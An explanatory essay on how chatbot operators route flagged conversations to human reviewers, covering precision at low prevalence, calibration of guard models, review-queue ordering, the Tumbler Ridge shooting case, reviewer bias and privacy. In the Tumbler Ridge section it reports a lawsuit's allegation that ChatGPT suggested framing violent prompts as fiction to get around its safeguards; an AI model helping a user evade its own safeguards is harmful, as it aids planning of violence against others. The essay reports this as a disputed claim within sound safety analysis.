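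OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing, the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). That autumn, OpenAI introduced the parental controls that include alerts to linked parents.

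An operator can test its alerts with a message that imitates a user in crisis. It should send one from an ordinary account late on a Saturday night, then record who responds and how long they take.

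## Choosing which conversations people read

### How prevalence shapes the queue

An alert is of little use to a reviewer who has already dismissed fifty false ones that morning. How often alerts are false depends partly on *prevalence*, the share of all messages that belong to the category being detected.

Suppose a service handles one million turns a day, 1 percent of them offensive, and its classifier has a recall of 90 percent. The classifier flags 9,000 of the 10,000 offensive turns, along with some of the 990,000 harmless ones:

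| False-alarm rate | Offensive turns flagged | Harmless turns flagged | Total flags | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 | 48% |

At one minute per flag, the first queue would take about 122 people an eight-hour shift to review, and the second about 39. More than five in six flags here are wrong, even though the false-alarm rate is only 5 percent.

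With prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, precision is:

*pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The classifier in the first row would have a precision of 95 percent on a benchmark in which half the messages are harmful. On real traffic, its precision can be far below 15 percent. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.01 percent of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a classifier for such messages had 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, fewer than one in 100 of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent.

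OpenAI's estimate is higher for users than for messages, at 0.07 percent of weekly users, so an operator that flags users instead of messages starts with a higher prevalence. However, someone who sends hundreds of messages has hundreds of chances to trigger a false alarm.

The number of flags is a poor guide to prevalence too. In the first row of the table, the classifier flags 5.85 percent of turns, nearly six times the true share of offensive ones. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest handles this problem. They use a standard correction from medical screening:

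prevalence = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In this example, the corrected prevalence is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1 percent. But the correction needs an accurate false-alarm rate. An operator that believed the rate was 4.5 percent instead of 5 would estimate the prevalence at 1.6 percent.

### The highest scores or the least certain ones

If the queue is too long, the operator has to decide what reviewers read first. The obvious choice is the messages with the highest scores. The alternative is the messages whose classification is least certain, those with scores closest to 0.5. One measure of uncertainty is *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the score. Scores of 0.97, 0.55 and 0.06 give uncertainties of about 0.03, 0.25 and 0.06, so the reviewer would read the message scoring 0.55 first and the one scoring 0.97 last.

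The better order depends on what happens to messages that nobody reads. If the software acts on them by itself, for example by warning the user, reviewers are most useful on the messages it is most likely to get wrong. If nothing happens until a person reads the message, as with a school's alert to a teacher, starting with the highest scores makes more sense, because an unread message scoring 0.97 is probably a real case that nobody handles.

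In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared the two review orders in a system where software decides on the comments people don't review. They trained BERT, an early language model, on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and tested it on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 English-language news sites.

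The model's AUROC fell from about 0.97 on Wikipedia to 0.78 on the news sites. Its accuracy, however, rose from 92 to 96 percent, because only about 2.5 percent of the news comments were toxic, compared with 9.6 percent on Wikipedia. Labeling every news comment harmless would have been about 97.5 percent accurate. An operator who checked only accuracy after moving a classifier to a new service could easily think the classifier had improved.

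To measure how well software and reviewers work together, Kivlichan and colleagues defined *review efficiency* as the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. If reviewers read a share *a* of all comments and always correct the model's mistakes, the accuracy of the combined system is:

OC-Acc(*a*) = Acc + *a* × RE(*a*)

Acc is the model's own accuracy and RE is the review efficiency. The system is right when the model is right or when a reviewer catches the model's mistake.

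For example, a model with 92 percent accuracy mislabels 80 of 1,000 comments. If reviewers read 100 of those 1,000 comments and find 40 mistakes, review efficiency is 40 percent, and correcting them raises accuracy to 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.40, or 96 percent. If they read 100 random comments instead, they would find about eight mistakes and raise accuracy only to 92.8 percent.

Reviewing the comments the model was least certain about first, rather than those with the highest scores, raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points in the best cases. On the Wikipedia comments, this order improved the combined system's AUROC more than any change to the model did, including averaging ten separately trained versions. An operator who can't afford a better classifier could still benefit from reordering the review queue, which costs almost nothing.

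The advantage didn't hold everywhere. On the news comments, with the model trained in the usual way, review efficiency was briefly higher for the highest scores once reviewers read about 2 percent of comments. The model wrongly flagged more comments than it missed, so reviewers who read enough of its positive predictions would find many mistakes. But reviewers who read only high-scoring comments would miss toxic comments with low scores. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest trying a mixture of the two orders where a person has to approve every removal. A mixture also seems a sensible default for chatbot review.

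They also assumed that reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that reviewers get one comment in ten wrong. In the example with 40 percent review efficiency, the model labels 60 of the 100 reviewed comments correctly and the reviewers raise that to 90, so accuracy rises to 95 percent instead of 96. With the random selection, the model already labels 92 correctly and the reviewers lower that to 90, making the system slightly worse. Review helps only when the model's error rate on the selected messages is higher than the reviewers'. Uncertain messages are probably harder for people too, which would reduce the gain further.

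### How far to trust a model's confidence

Choosing uncertain messages works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *Safety-Flag*, from September 2026, tests this on about 1,400 items from seven existing benchmarks. The benchmarks cover broad harms, prompts that only look dangerous, everyday moral judgments, attempts to trick a chatbot, a general safety taxonomy, offensive dialogue and implicit hate. About half the items from each benchmark are harmful, so a model can't do well by flagging everything.

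Six general-purpose open models chose "flag" or "do not flag" for every item. The probability each model gave to its chosen answer served as its confidence. The last column of this table gives the error rate on the half of the items that each model was most confident about, if people reviewed the other half:

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error | Errors without review | Errors in the confident half |
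| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Llama flagged 85 percent of the harmless items, so an operator using it would overload its reviewers with harmless conversations. The review queue would be short with OLMo, but reviewers would not see about half of the harmful conversations, because OLMo missed 54 percent of the harmful items.

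These are fairly small models from 2023 and 2024. According to the paper, the Qwen2.5-32B figures are only indicative because the runs mixed numerical precisions. GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model included for reference, flagged 9.7 percent of the harmless items and missed 19.4 percent of the harmful ones.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In a well-calibrated model, predictions made with 80 percent confidence are correct about 80 percent of the time (*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, 2026). To calculate the calibration error in the table, software sorts a model's answers into ten groups by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers. A group with 95 percent average confidence and 80 percent accuracy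 has a gap of 0.15.

All six models were overconfident. OLMo had almost the lowest calibration error but missed more harmful items than any other model, so a low calibration error doesn't make a model a good detector. The average error can also hide a large difference between harmful and harmless items. Llama's error was only 0.03 on harmful items but 0.73 on harmless ones, so its confidence meant very little when it wrongly flagged something.

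For all six models, self-reported confidence on a scale of 1 to 10 was better calibrated than the model's probabilities. But the probabilities were better at identifying likely mistakes, so an operator that has both should use the probabilities to order its review queue.

### Temperature scaling

The standard remedy for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*. Software converts the score *s* into log-odds, *z* = log[*s* / (1 − *s*)], divides by a number *T* called the temperature, and converts the result back into a score:

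new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))

A temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. *Safety-Flag* chose the temperature that best fitted the correct labels for each model on half of the items, then tested it on the other half. The best values ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. At Gemma's value of 6.2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.65. Over 20 random splits of the items, temperature scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model.

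Scaling never changes the order of the scores, and a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so reviewers who take the 1,000 least certain messages see the same 1,000 as before. But an operator with a threshold of 0.7 would flag the 0.98 message before scaling and not afterwards, so operators have to choose new thresholds after scaling.

Half of the *Safety-Flag* items are harmful, a far higher share than in most real traffic. Scores fitted to them would greatly overstate the chance of harm on an ordinary service, as Perspective's scores did. Adjusting the temperature can't correct this, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature. The operator also needs to shift all the scores down, by an amount estimated from its own traffic.

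### How much review reduces the errors

Sending people the half of the items that a model was least certain about reduced the error rate on the remaining half for every model. Gemma's fell from 17.3 to 8.4 percent, but OLMo's fell only from 32.2 to 24.7 percent, because OLMo often confidently passed harmful items. For example, it passed a statement that public schools should exclude disabled children, which a reviewer who reads only doubtful cases may never see.

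Review efficiency is useful for comparing ways of choosing messages from the same model, but it can mislead anyone comparing different models. Based on the error rates in the table, Gemma would have been wrong on about 26 percent of the half that people reviewed, and Llama on about 60 percent. Llama's reviewers would therefore look more than twice as productive, but only because Llama made more mistakes for them to fix. The errors that remain after review are a better measure for comparing models.

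When people reviewed only the least certain fifth of messages, Gemma's error rate on the rest was 12.6 percent. For the service with a million turns a day, a fifth is 200,000 turns, and *Safety-Flag* doesn't report results for reviewing only 1 or 2 percent. The method also needs scores that differ between messages, which it couldn't get from the reasoning guards that gave nearly all messages a score of 0 or 1.

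*Safety-Flag* ran four guard models on the same items, leaving out the moral judgments because the guards weren't designed for them:

| Guard | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| General models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |

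The guards raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated than the average general model. ShieldGemma missed half the harmful items, many of which fell outside the four kinds of harm in its policy. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks that share their names.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In a smaller test with four models and three benchmarks, swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" changed the main error from misses to false alarms, or the reverse, in four of twelve cases. On the moral judgments, OLMo's miss rate for harmful items fell from 80 to 2 percent, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3 to 73 percent. An operator should retest its thresholds after any change to the prompt, even one that looks cosmetic.

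### When the best model changes

*Safety-Flag* combines the two kinds of error into one cost:

*R* = (1 − *p*) × FA + *p* × *k* × Miss

FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, *p* is prevalence, and *k* is how many false alarms cost as much as one miss. The following costs per 100 messages use the error rates from the benchmark and count one false alarm as 1:

| | *p* = 1%, *k* = 1 | *p* = 1%, *k* = 50 | *p* = 50%, *k* = 10 |
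| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10.2 | 36.8 | 275.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.5 | 22.8 | 52.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.0 | 30.7 | 51.1 |
| No detector | 1.0 | 50.0 | 500.0 |

Of the three models, OLMo performs best when harmful messages are rare and a miss is no worse than a false alarm. Qwen performs best when harmful messages are also rare but a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and Gemma when harmful messages are common and missing them is much worse than a false alarm. A model that rechecks messages flagged by a first classifier might face a prevalence close to 50 percent. In the earlier example, 48 percent of the second queue was truly offensive.

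The row for no detector isn't in the paper, and it changes the recommendation for rare content. At 1 percent prevalence, flagging nothing has a lower weighted error than any of these models until a miss counts about 20 times as much as a false alarm. At that ratio, Qwen already has a lower weighted error than OLMo, so OLMo is never the best choice for an operator with this traffic.

For swearing, a ratio of 20 may be too high, and the operator could reasonably stop looking for it. For a message about suicide, *k* should be in the thousands at least, because a false alarm takes only a minute to read and a miss could lead to a death. This is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each category and perhaps to use different models.

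### A second model that predicts mistakes

A model's confidence in its answer is only one clue that it may be wrong. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) train a second, much simpler model to predict from several clues whether the first model's answer is correct. Most of the researchers work at Zefr, a content-moderation company.

The first model outputs a confidence level and one of four numbers, which mean no, yes, inconclusive because evidence is missing, or inconclusive because the policy doesn't settle the case. The second model uses these outputs, along with measurements of how the first model spread its probability over possible answers, to estimate the chance that the answer is right. If that chance is below a cutoff, the software sends the item to a person.

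The two kinds of "inconclusive" call for different responses. "Do that again and see what happens" could be a threat or a request for a chatbot to repeat a trick, so the model can't decide without earlier turns. The complaint about foreign agents losing refunds is unclear because the shop's policy doesn't specify whether R1 or S2 applies. Bachar and colleagues would send the first message to a senior reviewer and use the second to improve the policy. For a chatbot, the software could often supply the missing turns before involving a reviewer.

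On a public set of texts from OpenAI, the second model predicted the mistakes of nearly every model tested better than single measures of confidence did. For GPT-4o-mini, it sent 148 of about 900 judgments to people, while the best single measure sent 331. The reported cost was $38 with the second model, $132 with the best single measure, and $127 when every GPT-4o-mini judgment was trusted.

Those dollar figures overstate the method's savings. When a reviewer catches a mistake, the formula correctly leaves out the cost of that mistake but then also subtracts it from the total, so each catch counts twice. If the operator pays only for reviews and uncaught mistakes, the published results imply a saving of roughly $10 or less over always trusting the model, instead of $89.

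Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 64 percent of the cost of a mistake, so reviewing an item is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 64 percent. An operator looking for threats or suicidal messages would assign a much higher cost to mistakes and could save far more. The second model's advantage over single measures of confidence is more convincing, because the model needed fewer than half as many reviews.

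Results were mixed on a harder set of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The method helped with GPT-4o-mini but saved nothing with two of the open models. Asking the first model to reason step by step worsened the results, because it became more confident but no better calibrated. Training the second model also takes several hundred to a few thousand items with known answers, which a small organization may not have.

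### Thresholds on a busy day

A fixed threshold flags conversations regardless of how many reviewers are available to read them. If a fire destroys a delivery company's warehouse, its chatbot may receive ten times the usual number of furious messages, and the queue will grow until reviewers can't finish it.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this problem mathematically. Commonly, software accepts posts that score below one threshold, removes those above a higher one, and sends the rest to people. Their alternative weighs the expected harm of leaving each post to software against the extra delay that one more review would cause. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. People would review mildly doubtful posts on a quiet day, but on a busy day they would see only those where a wrong decision would do more damage.

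The method also considers how much harm varies among posts that look alike to the software. One kind of message might nearly always be slightly rude, while another is usually a joke but occasionally a real threat. Both could have the same average harm, but human review is much more useful for the second kind. In simulations, the method did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. Like Kivlichan and colleagues, Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers can see the true harm of whatever they read.

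They also point out that reviewers label only what the software sends them, so a classifier retrained on those labels learns nothing about the kinds of abuse it never flags. Their algorithm therefore sends reviewers some posts mainly because the labels would be informative, with no more than one such post waiting at a time.

### Reading what the software did not flag

An operator can't estimate the classifier's recall from reviewed flags alone. In the example with 18,900 flags, the 1,000 offensive turns that the classifier missed are among the 981,100 it didn't flag. The only way to estimate how many it missed is to read a random sample of the unflagged turns.

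Lawyers use the same method when they search company emails for evidence. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over a neck-worn cooling fan in which an order required the plaintiff to run an *elusion test*. The plaintiff had to review a random sample of the documents that its search terms had missed or that it had judged irrelevant.

The sample has to be large when the content is rare. Only about one in 980 of the unflagged turns is offensive. If the operator reads 1,000 of them, it has a 36 percent chance of finding none and concluding that the software misses nothing. But finding none in 1,000 is compatible with nearly 3,000 missed turns, which would put recall at about 75 percent. A sample of 10,000 would usually contain between 4 and 17 offensive turns, giving a recall estimate between 84 and 96 percent.

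Reviewers can find more offensive turns in the same reading time if the operator samples suspicious turns more heavily. Suppose 50,000 of the unflagged turns scored just below the threshold and the other 931,100 scored very low. Reviewers read 5,000 from each group and find 80 offensive turns in the first and one in the second. They read one in 10 turns from the first group and about one in 186 from the second, so the estimated number of missed offensive turns is 80 × 10 + 1 × 186 = 986. A plain random sample of 10,000 would have found about 10 offensive turns instead of 81.

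Dobi and colleagues use a more refined version at Pinterest, where each item's chance of selection depends on its views and its risk score. This method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. They warn against relying too heavily on the risk score. In a simulation, making the chance of selection proportional to the score cut the uncertainty of the estimate by about 46 percent, but using the fourth power of the score nearly tripled it from that lower level. With such extreme weights, a single low-scoring violation can count as a huge number of violations in the estimate.

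Pinterest has a language model label the sample, which costs about 95 percent less than having people do it. But when one item in 1,000 is a violation, a model that wrongly marks one harmless item in 1,000 will mark about as many harmless items as there are violations. People should therefore read every turn that the model marks, which might be only 20 in a sample of 10,000. They should also read some unmarked turns, because the model can miss violations.

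Flagged turns need checking as well. ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, warns that sampling only unreviewed documents can make recall look too high, and recommends also sampling those that reviewers have already accepted or rejected. For example, if reviewers dismissed 500 offensive turns as harmless, those turns would be missing from both the confirmed cases and the estimate of misses. Mixing the sampled turns into the normal queue without marking them also helps, since reviewers may read less carefully if they know a batch is almost certainly harmless.

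Reviewers can use random samples to estimate how much the software misses, but the samples often contain too few examples to show what kinds of content it misses. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes software that groups conversations by topic and compares how concerning each group looks with how often the company's safety classifiers flag its conversations. The classifiers flagged only 31 percent of conversations in a group about unconstrained role play on sensitive themes, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also flagged too many harmless conversations about choosing profile pictures.

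An operator could use the same comparison to find, say, that its software keeps missing insults in complaints about delivery drivers. The comparison won't find a single extreme case, because *Clio* detects only patterns shared by many conversations.

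## What reviewers decide, and where review fails

A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation has to decide whether it breaks the operator's rules and whether anyone is in danger. In the refund conversation, the customer's request for a racist joke breaks the shop's rules but endangers nobody. If someone writes politely that they can't face another week, the reviewer may be looking at an emergency even though the message breaks no rule.

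### From a flag to a ban or a call to the police

OpenAI published an account of its process in April 2026. The company's software analyses what users write and how they behave, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and *hash-matching*, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. For example, a user might spend several evenings writing about revenge on a former manager, then ask how to find out when the manager is alone in the office. A classifier might then flag the last message.

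A trained reviewer then reads the conversation around the flagged content. If the user is writing a crime novel, for example, the reviewer can dismiss the flag. If the reviewer finds a serious enough violation, OpenAI aims to cut off the user's access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal, and OpenAI then reviews the decision.

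A small share of cases are investigated further by staff, who assess the risk against structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user doesn't need to have named a target, a method and a time, so the messages about the manager might qualify without a date.

Distress is handled differently. If software and reviewers detect possible acute distress in a teenager, a linked parent may get an email, text message or push notification. The parent learns only what they need to keep the teenager safe and can't read the conversation. A campaign group that tested ChatGPT with simulated children in crisis found that these notices didn't arrive in almost all cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).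 The article relies on the group's press release and doesn't give the number of tests, so it is weak evidence of how often real notices fail.

OpenAI's account gives the order of the steps but has no figures for how many flags reviewers dismiss, how long they take or how many appeals succeed. An outsider can't tell from it how well any of the steps works.

### Who may read a chat, and for how long

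Other companies publish more about storage. These were the main terms in their policies in 2025:

| Company | Who may read chats | How long the company may keep them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Safety staff enforcing its usage policy, or staff with the user's consent | Flagged chats for two years, classifier scores for seven |
| Google, Gemini app | Trained reviewers, including contractors, who read a selection of chats | Reviewed chats for three years, separated from the user's account |
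| Microsoft, Azure | Authorised employees, for flagged material or suspicious patterns | 30 days |

Google's reviewers also read Gemini chats to improve the product, so they could see a conversation even if it hadn't been flagged. Deleting a chat didn't delete the copy that a reviewer had already seen.

Long storage helps a company notice someone who returns every few months with the same threat. But Anthropic's terms allow it to keep a score five years longer than the conversation. Once the text is deleted, nobody can reread it to check whether the flag was a mistake.

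### Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented case of human reviewers receiving a flag involves violence, not offensive language. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026).

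About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, but OpenAI banned the account. Eight months later, on 10 February 2026, the former user killed eight people, six of them at a school, and then died by suicide.

OpenAI explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had considered both whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

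The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on thirty lawsuits, filed in September, which allege that officials responsible for public relations overrode the safety team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claims about public relations false and said that the investigators report to him. Earlier suits allege that a report to the police would have exposed how many violent conversations ChatGPT has and put a stock market listing at risk (Insurance Journal, 2026). OpenAI denies this too. No court has ruled on the allegations.

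The ban also failed to keep the user out. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it found the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

An amended complaint from December alleges that the user kept planning there, and that ChatGPT suggested presenting violent prompts as fiction to get around its safeguards. In a motion filed two days earlier, OpenAI wrote that the model had declined more than 1,800 prompts and had urged the user in over 500 messages to seek professional help. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes both filings.

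OpenAI presumably cites those 1,800 refusals to show that its safeguards worked, but so many refusals are also a very strong signal that an account needs review. If many of them came from the second account, software that simply counted refusals per user would have put that account near the top of a review queue.

### What the case says about detection

Detection worked for the first account. The software flagged it eight months before the attack, and people read the messages. A better classifier would have changed nothing at that point, because the dispute is about what OpenAI should have done next.

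A single success doesn't reveal the software's recall, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many dangerous users it failed to flag that summer. Outsiders also don't know how many people wrote similar scenes and hurt nobody, which the reviewers needed to know to judge how alarming these messages were. The case also provides little evidence about detecting racism or anger, since someone can describe a shooting without using slurs or sounding angry.

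The reviewers probably also lacked important context. According to The Wall Street Journal, local police had visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A referral would have combined that history with the messages OpenAI had, which seems to me the best argument for a lower referral threshold in cases like this.

A call to the police still might not have prevented the attack, because they already knew about the guns and no one can say what they would have done with the messages. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's government, which sued OpenAI in September, argues that one phone call could have prevented it.

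### A lower threshold for referrals

OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months before O'Leary's letter, and no longer expected a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of the software's thresholds for violence. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

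OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That is roughly one referral for every six million of its 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI didn't report how many referrals led to arrests or charges, so their precision is unknown. It also gave no earlier figure for comparison, but it has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

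A referral can have serious consequences for the person reported, as in one case that OpenAI cited as a success. A farmer in Brazil allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. They held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

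His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators couldn't check whether the chatbot had proposed a story that the man was continuing, or whether it had tried to talk him out of a plan. Anyone who sends a transcript to the police should include both sides.

The public may soon be able to read the Tumbler Ridge conversations. A judge in California has ordered their release, with specific guidance on weapons and explosives redacted, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Readers will then be able to judge what the reviewers saw, although they will know about the shooting that followed, which the reviewers did not.

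### How far reviewers agree

The studies of review queues in the previous section assumed that reviewers are always right. For offensive language, it is often unclear what being right would mean. Even after passing a test, Wulczyn and colleagues' raters agreed only modestly on what counted as a personal attack.

Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness, but some depends on who the raters are. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people to rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their own beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. More conservative raters showed the same pattern.

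Judgments of toxicity also vary with experience. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. Those who had been harassed online were more likely to call a randomly chosen comment toxic, as were young adults and LGBTQ+ people.

Both studies used social media posts, while *DICES* (2023), a dataset from Google researchers and colleagues, applies the same idea to chatbots. In one part, 123 people from the United States each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into bad replies. Most datasets have three to five raters per item and keep the majority view. With 123 raters, a researcher can distinguish conversations that nearly everyone finds unsafe from those that divide people, and can check whether the disagreement follows age, gender or ethnicity.

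An operator can't show each conversation to 123 people. It might ask three and take the majority verdict, which corrects mistakes on clear cases but does less for divisive ones. If 90 percent of a company's reviewers would call a message a violation, a majority of three will do so 97 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a single reviewer. If only 40 percent would call it a violation, a majority of three will still do so 35 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a single reviewer. The outcome for the user in such a case still depends on which reviewers are working that day.

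Differences in strictness between reviewers also affect the operator's statistics. If a strict reviewer confirms 70 of 100 flags and a lenient colleague confirms 50 of the same 100, the software's measured precision is 70 percent or 50 percent, with no change to the software. A company that replaces its review team could easily mistake such a shift for a change in the classifier's quality. Having both teams review the same few dozen old cases would reveal the difference in strictness.

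Written rules with examples reduce disagreement among reviewers. Reviewers who share a background also agree more, but their agreement can be misleading. If nobody on a team speaks African American English, the whole team may judge a harmless message in that dialect to be rude.

### Does the flag sway the reader?

Before reading a conversation, a reviewer knows that software has flagged it, and the screen shows a label such as "hate, 0.91".

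Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied a situation close to that of reviewers who see a classifier's answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 410 people labeled texts in subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but did make them more confident. People adopted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed. A company that measured its classifier against reviewers who had seen the classifier's answer would therefore overestimate its performance.

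The evidence from medicine is starker. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 percent. Reading a chat is a very different task, and reviewers who see wrong flags all day may learn to distrust them. I still expect a confident score to make a tired reviewer more likely to agree with it.

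Reviewers can also make the opposite error and dismiss a conversation that needs action. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A queue full of false alarms carries the same danger, because a reviewer who has dismissed 99 conversations in a row is likely to dismiss the hundredth even if it needs action.

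An operator can test for both errors by hiding the score from reviewers in a random share of cases and comparing the decisions. It can also add a few old cases with known answers to the queue. Showing the category lets reviewers open self-harm cases first, so a sensible compromise is to show the category from the start and reveal the score only after the reviewer has decided.

### How many alerts are harmless

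Chatbot companies rarely publish the share of alerts that reviewers dismiss. The best figure I know of comes from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, which used Gaggle, a company that scans pupils' school accounts and has its own staff screen alerts before they go out. The Associated Press obtained the district's records and reported in 2025 that Gaggle had alerted it to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues. More than 200 were false alarms about homework.

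Even after one round of human review, the precision of Gaggle's alerts was only a little over a third, as judged by the schools. That may be acceptable if the alerts they upheld include pupils in real danger, and officials could be wrong about some of the alerts they dismissed. Gaggle covers documents and emails as well as chats, so precision might be higher or lower for a homework chatbot. But pupils bring creative writing and essays about violence to homework chatbots, and these could also cause false alarms.

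### The strain of reading

Reviewing is also unpleasant work. OpenAI's early toxicity detector depended on workers in Kenya, employed by the contractor Sama, who labelled passages describing violence and sexual abuse. Perrigo reported in TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) that they took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. All four workers TIME interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them. Three said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama disputed this and put the number at 70.

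Even the workers' higher figures are far below the pace typically used in staffing estimates. Two hundred passages in nine hours is one every 2.7 minutes. The shorter queue in the previous section needs 39 people at one minute per flag, but 106 at 2.7 minutes. If an operator hires only 39, a backlog will build up or reviewers will skim.

Regularly moving reviewers off the worst material protects them from strain, but it can reduce accuracy because it takes the most experienced reviewers away from the hardest cases. Reducing false alarms would do little to relieve the strain, since most of the distressing messages are correctly flagged. Shorter shifts, counselling and the right to skip a case help more directly, but they all cost money.

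### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't post in public. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist argues that prompts have more in common with private messages, emails and search queries than with social media posts. Canada's earlier online harms bill exempted private messages and, with one narrow exception for child sexual abuse material, didn't require companies to search for harmful content. Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, warns that extending such a law to chatbots would lead to monitoring of the private exchanges that the bill had exempted.

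Geist also objects to compulsory reports to the police, because a company that is penalized for staying silent, but not for a mistaken report, will report too much. This harms people who were venting, writing fiction or asking for help. OpenAI made a similar point about Tumbler Ridge when it told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause. Another risk, which Geist doesn't discuss, is that a suicidal person who expects a police visit may not write anything.

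Stored conversations can also reach the authorities without being flagged. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data between January and June 2026, along with 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. A company that keeps flagged chats longer has more data to hand over.

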